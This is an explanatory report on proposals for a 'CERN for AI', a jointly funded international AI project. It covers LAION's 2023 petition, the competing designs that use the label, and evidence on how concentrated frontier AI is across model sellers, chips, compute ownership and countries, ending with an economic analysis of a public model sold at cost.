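# Could a shared international research project make frontier AI less concentrated and keep it safe?

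## What is being proposed, and what is the argument for it?

A "CERN for AI" is an AI project that several governments would fund and oversee together, roughly as European governments do with the physics laboratory CERN. The idea goes back to 2017 and became popular in 2023, after a handful of private companies had pulled well ahead of universities and governments in building the most capable AI systems. Supporters hope that a joint project would reduce those companies' control of the technology and make it safer, and some offer it as the alternative to slowing AI down by law. Supporters use the name for different projects. Some want a public laboratory that competes with the companies, while others want to merge the companies' efforts into one.

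CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded by treaty in 1954 and still fund jointly. Its members share machines that few of them would build alone, and physicists everywhere can use its results.

### The basic terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The models at the frontier change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was among them when the first of the 2023 proposals came out, but it has long since fallen behind. In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the frontier models of a year before were already outdated and widely available.

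Developers train a model with a program that works through an enormous body of text, images and other data, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its output is good. Those numbers are the model weights. They matter politically because they are more or less the whole product in a file. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. The leading companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so customers send requests and get answers without ever holding the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot take them back.

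Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, comes from specialised chips, tens of thousands of them or more in one place. *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimated that the largest training run of 2023 took about ten billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. This scale is the main reason people compare AI research to particle physics, since a good university department can have ideas about AI but cannot buy a hundred thousand chips.

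Many of the proposals have little in common with CERN beyond the name, so this report uses "shared public project" to mean any AI development effort that several governments fund and oversee.

### LAION's petition

On 29 March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit best known for a collection of captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, launched a petition for such a project. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen et al., 2023) asked the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and any other willing country to build a publicly funded supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 top-end AI chips. It was a response to an open letter from the same month, in which the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, and its co-signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at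 least six months.

Under the plan, experts from machine learning and supercomputing would run the facility, overseen by elected institutions in the member countries. They would release the models openly and also let researchers see the training data, which goes further than publishing weights. Small companies and public agencies could then adapt a model to their own purposes while keeping control of it and of their data. The plan also included safety laboratories for dangerous work, with graded security levels like those of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Experts there would study developments that most scientists expect to do serious harm, design countermeasures in time, and make their findings public.

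Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), a commentary by Alek Tarkowski, identified two meanings of "democratise" in LAION's petition: elected bodies oversee the development, and everybody gets the technology. Either is possible without the other, since a parliament could oversee a laboratory that releases nothing, and a company can put its model weights online without parliamentary oversight.

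LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, gave more details a month later in an interview with the news site Sifted. *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* (Smith, 2023) reported that he expected the machine to cost governments between $1 billion and $5 billion. A board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses would decide quickly who got computing time, provided applicants passed "basic security checks". Politicians and scientists would elect the board, "without years of bureaucracy". This would give voters much less direct control than the petition's wording suggests, and the security checks sound less strict than graded laboratories.

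The petition's target of 100,000 chips was far more than a public machine would have needed in spring 2023 to match the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Juijn and his co-authors estimate that cluster was equivalent to only 2,000 to 5,000 newer chips. By the time they published in September 2024, the target was no longer unusual, since the company xAI was already running 100,000 chips by itself. They wanted €30–35 billion over three years for a European project.

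The petition achieved little as a campaign. Its public signing page, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), records 3,627 signatures by the close in June 2023. The page lists the petition as failed because the organisers never handed it in, although the timeline on the same page shows a submission on 1 June. The text is still worth taking seriously because it contains nearly the whole case for a shared public project in about a page.

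### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, LAION's reasoning goes like this.

1. A few companies dominate frontier AI, and universities, public agencies and entire countries are coming to depend on them. In economic terms the market is an oligopoly, a market in the hands of a few firms. How much weight this can bear depends on how concentrated frontier AI is, and why, where concentration means the degree to which a few firms or countries hold AI capability, sales or compute.
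2. Public money can build models comparable to the companies' own. The petition has a number of chips but no budget and no timetable. Could a public project keep up with the leading companies, and what do earlier international projects show about the odds?
3. Open release spreads the capability to everyone else. Here one has to ask how a public project would weaken the hold of a few companies, given that a free model does not come with the chips to run it or the customers to use it.
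4. Open scrutiny, together with secure laboratories for the riskiest work, keeps the technology safe. That raises two separate questions: whether a shared project would be safer than competing companies, and whether anyone can share advanced models widely without making misuse easier.
5. Slowing down would be worse, because companies and states would carry on in the dark while public researchers lost the means to check them. This is a claim about whether a shared project is better than regulation or a pause.

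LAION concludes from these premises that governments should build the facility and should not try to slow the research. The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that governments would join and that companies would lend their staff and know-how or at least not get in the way. The petition names the countries LAION wants to take part but does not discuss whether they or the companies would.

Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that the laboratory should be international. One rich country could build the machine alone, or a group of them could buy open developers computing time on existing machines. *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) quotes a critic who made a similar point about the EU, saying it could build on EuroHPC, its existing public-private supercomputing partnership, "instead of reinventing the wheel". The case for an international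 project depends on its cost. If the project costs a few billion dollars, the case for a treaty organisation is rather weak. At tens of billions the case is stronger, but there is also more doubt about whether governments will pay and keep paying.

The proposal depends most on its premise about safety, which has the least support. LAION thinks many people will find problems faster than a few, as with open-source software. Smith suggested to Schuhmann that this might be like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann replied that a model is less like a weapon than like "a magic wand", and that most people who hold one will use it well. He added that the computer viruses of the 1990s did not overwhelm the internet because most users had an interest in keeping it safe. This is a reasonable argument, but it works only where the well-meaning majority can repair damage about as fast as a malicious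 few can cause it. Ho and colleagues, writing three months after the petition, thought an international body might find it hard to share cutting-edge AI broadly without also spreading dangerous technology, if the most powerful systems turn out to be easy to copy and useful for both good and harm.

The petition also proposes secure laboratories to address this worry, but that proposal is in some tension with the rest of the petition. If some work is too dangerous to do outside a high-security building, then presumably some models are too dangerous to post online. LAION does not say which models those are or who would decide.

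LAION's case against slowing down calls the pause "understandable but untenable" on its own site and "misguided" on openPetition, where the text also names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as the monopolists. Schuhmann's own reason was that legislating a slowdown was "a lost battle". He told Smith that a company like OpenAI would go on with its research even if it could not release the results. In LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament*, about the EU's draft AI Act, the signatories did welcome regulation and oversight, but objected to broad rules that would hamper open-source research.

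### How the label spread

The name "CERN for AI" is older than the worry about companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed it in public at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He had in mind thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, according to a blog post from the time, apicciano's *Gary Marx* (the title gets his name wrong). He saw a problem in how science pays for AI research, because academic laboratories were small and the large laboratories belonged to industry. When Stix (2021) surveyed European AI policy, Marcus was still the proposal's only advocate, and its status was "unclear".

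Two related campaigns won more support among researchers. ELLIS, a plan for a European machine-learning laboratory, and CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories, both appeared in 2018, and CLAIRE's open letter gathered more than 1,900 supporters. According to Stix, the two groups feared that Europe's research was too scattered to compete, and they agreed to push together for shared computing "at Google scale". Neither campaign was aimed at open models or secure laboratories.

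In 2023 the label quickly shifted to large general-purpose models. CLAIRE's reading list *CERN for AI* includes a June piece by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on catastrophic risks and an October piece in which Marcus returned to the idea, this time in connection with global governance. It also includes a letter to the Financial Times from 21 June, less than three months after the petition, headed "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric".

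European officials then took up the idea. In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. Four months later *Europe's Choice* (von der Leyen, 2024), the programme for her second term as Commission president, promised that Europe would combine its efforts in a European AI Research Council, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The promise is a single sentence in a chapter on productivity, a few lines below the ambition to make Europe "a global leader in AI innovation", and it does not mention open models or secure laboratories.

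By February 2025, the comparison to CERN had extended to InvestAI, a €200 billion investment programme that included €20 billion of EU money. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, which had campaigned for a European CERN for AI, called the sum "very promising" but told Research Professional News that nobody yet knew where the facilities would be or how they would be run. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, which hosts CERN.

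The people behind CLAIRE (now abbreviated CAIRNE) found this exasperating. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article on the news site Science Business, lists what they say made CERN work. A treaty established CERN, which gives it legitimacy and funding that outlasts governments. All its funding is public, no company or single country directs it, and each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body. By that standard, a public-private investment fund is not a CERN, though it might still be sensible.

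Meanwhile, the Swiss government had launched its own "CERN for AI", the International Computation and AI Network. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a decentralised network that pools computing power, data and talent. The label has therefore been used for both a central laboratory and a decentralised network.

In 2026 the Simon Institute, a Geneva policy organisation, tried to count the uses of the phrase "CERN for AI". It found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong whose author gave the figures in a reply drafted with the AI model Claude. By the same account, they cover four different things: a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project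 to build frontier models.

### Four designs under one name

For judging the argument, a slightly different sorting is more useful, by what would happen to the companies and to the models.

One design is a public rival with open models. A public rival is a shared public project that competes with private companies. LAION's facility is the standard example.

Some proposals would also create a rival to the companies, but limit membership to bridge powers, which are countries that have real AI talent and resources but cannot sustain frontier development alone. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would join the EU and its closest neighbours with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A more recent petition, openPetition's *AI That Works for You*, adds Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea and calls for $100–200 billion of public investment, part of it for a CERN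 for AI. The aim is less to give everyone the technology than to keep these countries from having to depend on someone else for it.

A single joint project would replace or absorb the separate frontier efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes one international facility to carry out all frontier training. An inspection agency alongside it would check compliance with AI rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear ones, and only countries that accepted verifiable rules could import large numbers of chips. The policy researcher Miles Brundage also leans towards a merged, secure project, though in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* Brundage is "not totally sure" that it is the right plan.

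The last design is a laboratory for safety research only. Ho and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project", patterned on CERN, that would not build frontier AI. It would have plenty of compute and engineers, borrow models from companies under agreements, and work out how to make them reliable and harder to misuse. They proposed a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative", like the vaccine and disease funds such as Gavi, to develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. They doubted whether companies would hand over their most valuable models to the safety project, and whether it was wise to draw safety researchers away from the places where models are built. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier supports this general kind of work for a different reason, which is that countries should study the risks together before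 they write the rules.

| Design | Example | What happens to the companies | What happens to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rival | Schuhmann and colleagues | They carry on and face a public competitor | Open release, with secure laboratories for high-risk work |
| Partnership of bridge powers | Centre for Future Generations | They carry on and face a public competitor | Open or closed, depending on the danger |
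| Single joint project | Future of Life Institute | They stop training frontier models separately | The project shares them out under inspection |
| Safety laboratory | Ho and colleagues | They carry on and lend their models | It has none of its own to release and publishes safety findings |

The proposals in this table differ mainly in two choices. The first is whether to add a competitor or merge the existing ones. LAION thinks too few organisations can build frontier AI, and proposes another that would give its models away. Those who favour a merger think the problem is that several organisations are racing. This creates race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead, and another competitor, even a public one, could well make it worse. A complete merger would end the race but leave a single organisation in control.

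The other choice is whether to release the models or restrict them. LAION is near the open end. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is near the restricted end. It proposes a merged project called MAGIC, which would share a research breakthrough with the outside world only once its staff had shown it to be safe. Staged access falls in between, giving users more or less access to a model depending on how dangerous it is and how trustworthy they are. Juijn and colleagues want something similar, with openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary".

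In principle, either a public rival or a single joint project could publish everything or keep its weights private. In practice, the people who most fear concentration tend to want release, while those who most fear accidents and misuse tend to want a merger with restrictions.

The proposals also differ on the pause. MAGIC comes with a worldwide moratorium on training any AI above a set amount of computing power outside the project, and the Future of Life Institute's version needs chip controls to work. LAION launched its petition to prevent a much milder measure. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that almost nobody openly defends a merger combined with a pause, and that most supporters want either a new laboratory or a safety centre and rarely distinguish between the two. MAGIC is at least one exception, but supporters do confuse the proposals, and this matters because evidence for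 one CERN for AI can be evidence against another. If open weights turn out to make serious misuse easy, for example, the case for LAION's plan weakens and the case for MAGIC improves.

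## How concentrated is frontier AI, and why?

LAION's argument assumes that a few companies dominate frontier AI. That could mean that few firms sell the models, few countries hold the compute, or few people make the decisions. Each kind of concentration can exist without the others. If ten rival sellers were all in California, the world would still depend on one country, while a single public laboratory could in principle answer to millions of voters.

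Concentration is currently high on all three counts. But the industry's tightest bottleneck is a Taiwanese chip manufacturer rather than a model company, and the model companies compete with each other harder than the word "dominate" suggests.

### The companies that sell models

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead by revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI at over $40 billion. These are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Estimates for the whole generative AI market that summer ran from $175 billion to almost $200 billion, so the two companies take between 53% and 60% of it. Which of them is ahead, and by how much, is less certain than these figures suggest, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books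 only its share.

OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of AI start-up revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as those two, according to *Leading AI companies*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

Chatbot traffic gives a different ranking. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), using estimates by the traffic firm Similarweb, gave ChatGPT 56.6% of visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%. Economists often boil such a list down to one number with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares, so that large firms count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal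 firms score 1,000. For the three leading chatbots:

56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² = 3,204 + 610 + 137 = 3,951

The other four share the remaining 7%. They add 12 points to the index if they are all the same size and at most 49 if one of them has nearly everything, so the total is just under 4,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market split equally among about two and a half firms would have the same index (10,000 divided by the index gives the number of firms).

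About a year earlier, the market was much closer to a monopoly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports that Gemini's share rose from 7.3% to 26.7% over the same twelve months. Together, these changes lowered the index from about 6,100 to about 3,700. The fall seems to have stopped since then, although the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same chatbots. ChatGPT's share of the phone app market also fell, from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok's share of web visits stayed at around 3%, so market shares depend a good deal on whether one counts app use or web visits.

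Surveys of business customers disagree about which company leads. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that Anthropic led in mid-2025 with 32% of usage, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. The venture capital firm a16z later put OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%. Both found that OpenAI was losing share.

All of this fits an oligopoly whose leader could lose its place better than it fits an open market. ChatGPT lost traffic mostly to Google, which has more chips than anyone, and Anthropic, which has raised enormous sums. No university spin-off or public laboratory appears in any of these rankings.

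### Chips and clouds

The model companies depend on a much smaller number of suppliers. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Nvidia, which designs chips but has others make them, accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Chips designed by Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

Rivals could weaken Nvidia's position. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But competition between chip designers does little to reduce their dependence on TSMC, which manufactures for nearly all of them.

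Most finished AI chips go to a few very large technology companies, which use some themselves and rent out the rest as cloud services. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Compute is spread more evenly than chatbot traffic, but some of its owners also develop models, so an AI company that rents from Google is paying a competitor for its most important input.

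### The countries that hold the compute

Supporters of a project among bridge powers tend to start from different figures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It argues that mid-sized economies cannot reach the frontier alone and should try to reach it together.

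The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's dataset of the large AI chip clusters it could identify as of May 2025. The list is far from complete. A chart in the memo, labelled October 2025, shows the equivalent of about 1.08 million H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit) in the whole United States, but OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million by December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The list probably also misses a larger share of chips in some countries than in others, so the national shares may be wrong too. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

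In October 2026 the same research group published a count based on customs records instead. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That summary has no figure for the EU, so the earlier figure of 5% is still the latest available. The drop from 75% to 72% does not mean that the American share is shrinking, since the methods differ and the newer figure averages over more than four years. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

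Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of all the compute China has. Whether China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%, the United States has at least five times as much. Domestic production is not about to close the gap, since Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

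### The people who decide

No standard index measures how few people decide what frontier AI gets built and who may use it. One rough approach is to count the organisations with enough chips to train frontier models. Epoch AI tracks five leading developers, all American-owned.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
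| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent's |

If the chief executive, the board and a few senior researchers make the main choices at each company, then perhaps a hundred people decide how the most capable American models are trained and released. That number is a guess, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion that very few people make these decisions. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the count should also include decision-makers at the companies that lease them computing capacity, since those companies could in principle decline to renew the leases.

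Governments can overrule all of these people. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). A customer in Berlin or Seoul could have switched to another American supplier, but the same government has jurisdiction over that one too. For everyone outside the United States, more American suppliers would therefore lower prices but add little security against losing access. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not capture this dependence on one government, because it measures only firms' market shares.

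### Why there are so few

The usual economic explanation begins with fixed costs. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion developing equally good models, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million. Development then costs the larger company $10 per customer and the smaller one $100. The larger company can undercut its rival, or charge the same price and invest the difference in its next model, which brings in more customers. In the extreme case, a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Abecassis and colleagues see tendencies toward natural monopoly in frontier AI and expect "winner-take-most markets".

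Economies of scale are weaker in AI than in ordinary software. Another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to make, but every chatbot answer uses chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. A company with serving costs on that scale still benefits from being large, but much less than Microsoft did with Windows.

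A developer has to keep paying the fixed cost because each model stays at the frontier for some months before the company needs another one. The final training run also uses less than half of the research compute. At OpenAI in 2024, most of it went into experiments, presumably including many that failed. A newcomer that budgets for only one training run, even at the billions of dollars that some forecasters expect by 2028, has therefore left out most of the cost.

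Abecassis and colleagues cite OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic as evidence that the leaders' advantage will last. These investments show that rich companies expect large rewards, but they are poor evidence for a single winner because they back competing companies.

Chips and capital are a more immediate barrier. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a "binding constraint" on building AI computing capacity in 2026. Demand exceeded the manufacturers' forecasts, and new factories take years to build. Buyers who can order early and in bulk have an advantage in such a shortage, and the report warns that rising prices may shut out researchers.

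The largest cloud companies spend sums that are hard to compete with. They made $156 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026 and were trending towards $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Brookings gives a similar figure of over $700 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though not all of it is for AI. It also quotes an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was almost $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs.

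You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better AI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This growth can be read as evidence that the cost of competing at the frontier is rising fast. It can also be read as evidence that a company with about $1 billion in annual revenue at the start of 2025 could overtake the market leader within about eighteen months, which would be strange in a natural monopoly.

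Talent matters apart from money. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They see this as good news for bridge powers, which might bring some of these researchers back. But it illustrates the problem at least as well, since so many of them left. Citation counts also measure the influence of papers, which may not reflect the ability to run a training job on a hundred thousand chips.

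Data is probably a smaller barrier than people used to think. Most training data is public, according to the same memo, and the expensive part is material that companies pay experts to write or label. This is a fixed cost like the others. User data could in theory give an incumbent an advantage that money cannot buy, because a billion users show a company where its model fails. But Claude had only 1.4% of chatbot traffic about a year before its developer, Anthropic, led the industry in revenue. This shows that having the most popular chatbot was not decisive, but not that user data is worthless, since Anthropic will have learned plenty from programmers and business customers who never visit its website.

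The last cause could eventually outweigh the rest. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model can use it to build the next one before anyone else has access to anything as good. A lead of a few months might then grow by itself. AI use inside the laboratories is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. But spending doesn't show how much faster the research is going, and that is hard to tell from outside.

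### Are the followers falling behind?

If leads were compounding in this way, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models should be growing. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that gap at about four months on its general capabilities index, slightly wider than before. That is not a runaway lead, but the estimate covers only released models, and a compounding advantage would appear first in models that companies have not released.

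The lag also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI. Abecassis and colleagues give a lag of three months for certain capabilities in one part of their memo and more than six in another. The lag can also change abruptly. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks.

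For many buyers, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models could do many routine jobs for up to fifty times less. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, Chinese models' share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. OpenRouter's users are presumably more willing than most to shop around, and the overwhelming majority of revenue still goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, the leaders can't charge what they like for ordinary work when customers can get models a few months behind the frontier for a small fraction of the price.

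This competition depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to give their models away. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for an end to such releases as the models become more dangerous. If the releases stopped, the market could quickly become much more concentrated, even if its economics stayed the same.

The trend differs by layer. Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated and is not visibly becoming less so. Ownership of compute is becoming concentrated in fewer companies and even more in one country. Several model developers remain close rivals and the lead has changed hands, but the cost of joining them keeps rising. The five developers in the table used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the 17 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories could take a much larger share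 within a few years, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's.

LAION's premise therefore holds, but its remedy would add another developer in model development, where competition is already strongest. A public laboratory would still have to wait for chips from TSMC behind customers who spend more in a quarter than most governments have offered in total.

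## How would a public project weaken the hold of a few companies?

Supporters expect a public laboratory to weaken the large companies' hold on the market because it would have different aims. It could sell at cost, give its models away and promise never to cut anyone off. If it behaved like another company, it would take a few points of market share at best. Economists call a market where such an organisation competes with private firms a mixed oligopoly. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, describes the public firm as a "regulatory instrument", since the government uses it to correct the market by competing in it instead of writing rules for it.

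*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI in the most detail. It proposes that bridge powers merge their national AI efforts into a "Public AI Company", modelled on the European aircraft maker. The members would share compute, a single online service for customers, and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from general data. National bodies would then adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly the same aircraft. Tan and colleagues have little faith in research consortia, in which they include the CERN for AI proposals, because the participants have little reason to make a product that people use. They have a point, since even Mistral, France's best-known AI company and a commercial business with capable models, had less than 4% of the French chatbot market by their figures.

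### Paying for training once

Six countries that each train a general-purpose model pay six times for roughly the same thing. Tan and colleagues cite $30 million for a public model and $500 million for a public data centre as examples of national spending too small to compete with the leading laboratories. If countries pooled this money, they might be able to build one competitive model. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan wrote in the Taipei Times in 2025 that a shared base model would let firms such as Mistral and Cohere move up to 70% of their pre-training budgets into adapting and distributing models, but they did not show how they arrived at that figure.

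A more general argument is that building the same model several times is wasteful, and so is restricting access to it once it exists. One person's use of a model's weights takes nothing away from anyone else. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classes language models as "quasi-public goods" because they have this property but their owners can still exclude people.

But if duplication is wasteful among six governments, it is also wasteful among five American companies. In Poyago-Theotoky's textbook case of natural monopoly, a second firm that takes half the customers leaves both firms selling below cost. The fixed-cost argument therefore supports a merger or a regulated monopoly better than it supports another competitor. Tan and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest in an appendix that each national body could become a public utility, and add that a utility "is often just a regulated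 monopoly".

Sharing the cost reduces concentration between countries, because the members get a model that none of them could afford alone. Within the group it increases concentration, because several national developers become one. Tan and colleagues also counted on good timing, writing in August 2025 that speculative money for frontier training had begun to taper. Cloud companies' spending has kept rising since then.

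### A base model that anyone can adapt

The small companies that Schuhmann and colleagues had in mind would fine-tune the public model, training it a little further on their own data. No supplier could then change the model they rely on. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) formalizes the same idea in an economic model, in which greater openness lowers what a firm must spend to reach a given quality in its own application. This should help companies that build on AI. It also spreads some decisions more widely, since a hospital or a ministry can decide for itself how its version behaves.

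Publishing a model's weights does less to loosen the leading companies' hold on customers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that customers buy a service, which includes the weights, software that steers the model through a task, search and other tools, computers to run it all, and a contract with a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Taboga cites data from mid-2025 on OpenRouter, where developers can switch models more easily than almost anywhere else. Closed models handled roughly 80% of the traffic there, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well.

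That loyalty did not last, and by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but the fall is too large to be explained by differences in measurement.

Most people would be no better off if a public laboratory only posted its model's weights online, because somebody also has to run the model. When Moonshot released its near-frontier model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ran out of capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers within days. *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a 2025 paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues, calls for public infrastructure to run and deliver open models. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility already does this on a small scale. It offers the Swiss open model Apertus free of charge, on computers contributed by organisations including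 Singapore's national AI programme, Australia's national computing centre and Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's involvement suggests that it is hard to leave the large companies out.

### A public service sold at cost

A public project could weaken dominant companies most directly by offering their customers something cheaper. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares this to a public option in health care, with a government model setting a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or beat.

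How much this lowers prices depends on how good the public model is. Suppose users value the best private model at $10 per unit of use and the public one at $7, and that serving a unit of either costs $1. Without the public model, a private firm with no close rival can charge up to $10. If the public model sells at its serving cost of $1, each user gains $6 from choosing it (7 − 1). The private firm has to leave its customers at least as well off, so

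highest private price = 10 − (7 − 1) = $4.

The firm's margin falls from $9 to $3, the gap in value between the two models, so the firm profits only from its lead over the public model. If the public model falls behind and is worth only $3, users gain $2 from it and the private price can rise to $8. A public model worth $1 or less would not lower the private price.

"At cost" also doesn't specify which costs are included. In the example, taxpayers pay for training and users pay only for serving. A conventional utility recovers its investment through its prices, and Tan and colleagues suggest that an AI utility might have to do so within two or three years, because models become outdated much faster than pipelines. If the public project spent $6 billion on training and spread it over 2 billion units, it would add $3 to the price of each unit and charge $4. Users would then gain only $3 from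 the public model, and the private firm could charge $7. A project that has to recover its training costs from users therefore holds down private prices much less than one funded by taxes.

The public model doesn't need many users to weaken the hold of a few companies. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that open-weight models lower closed providers' prices mainly because customers could leave, while the structure of the market stays nominally the same. A government therefore couldn't judge from a tiny market share alone whether a public project was working.

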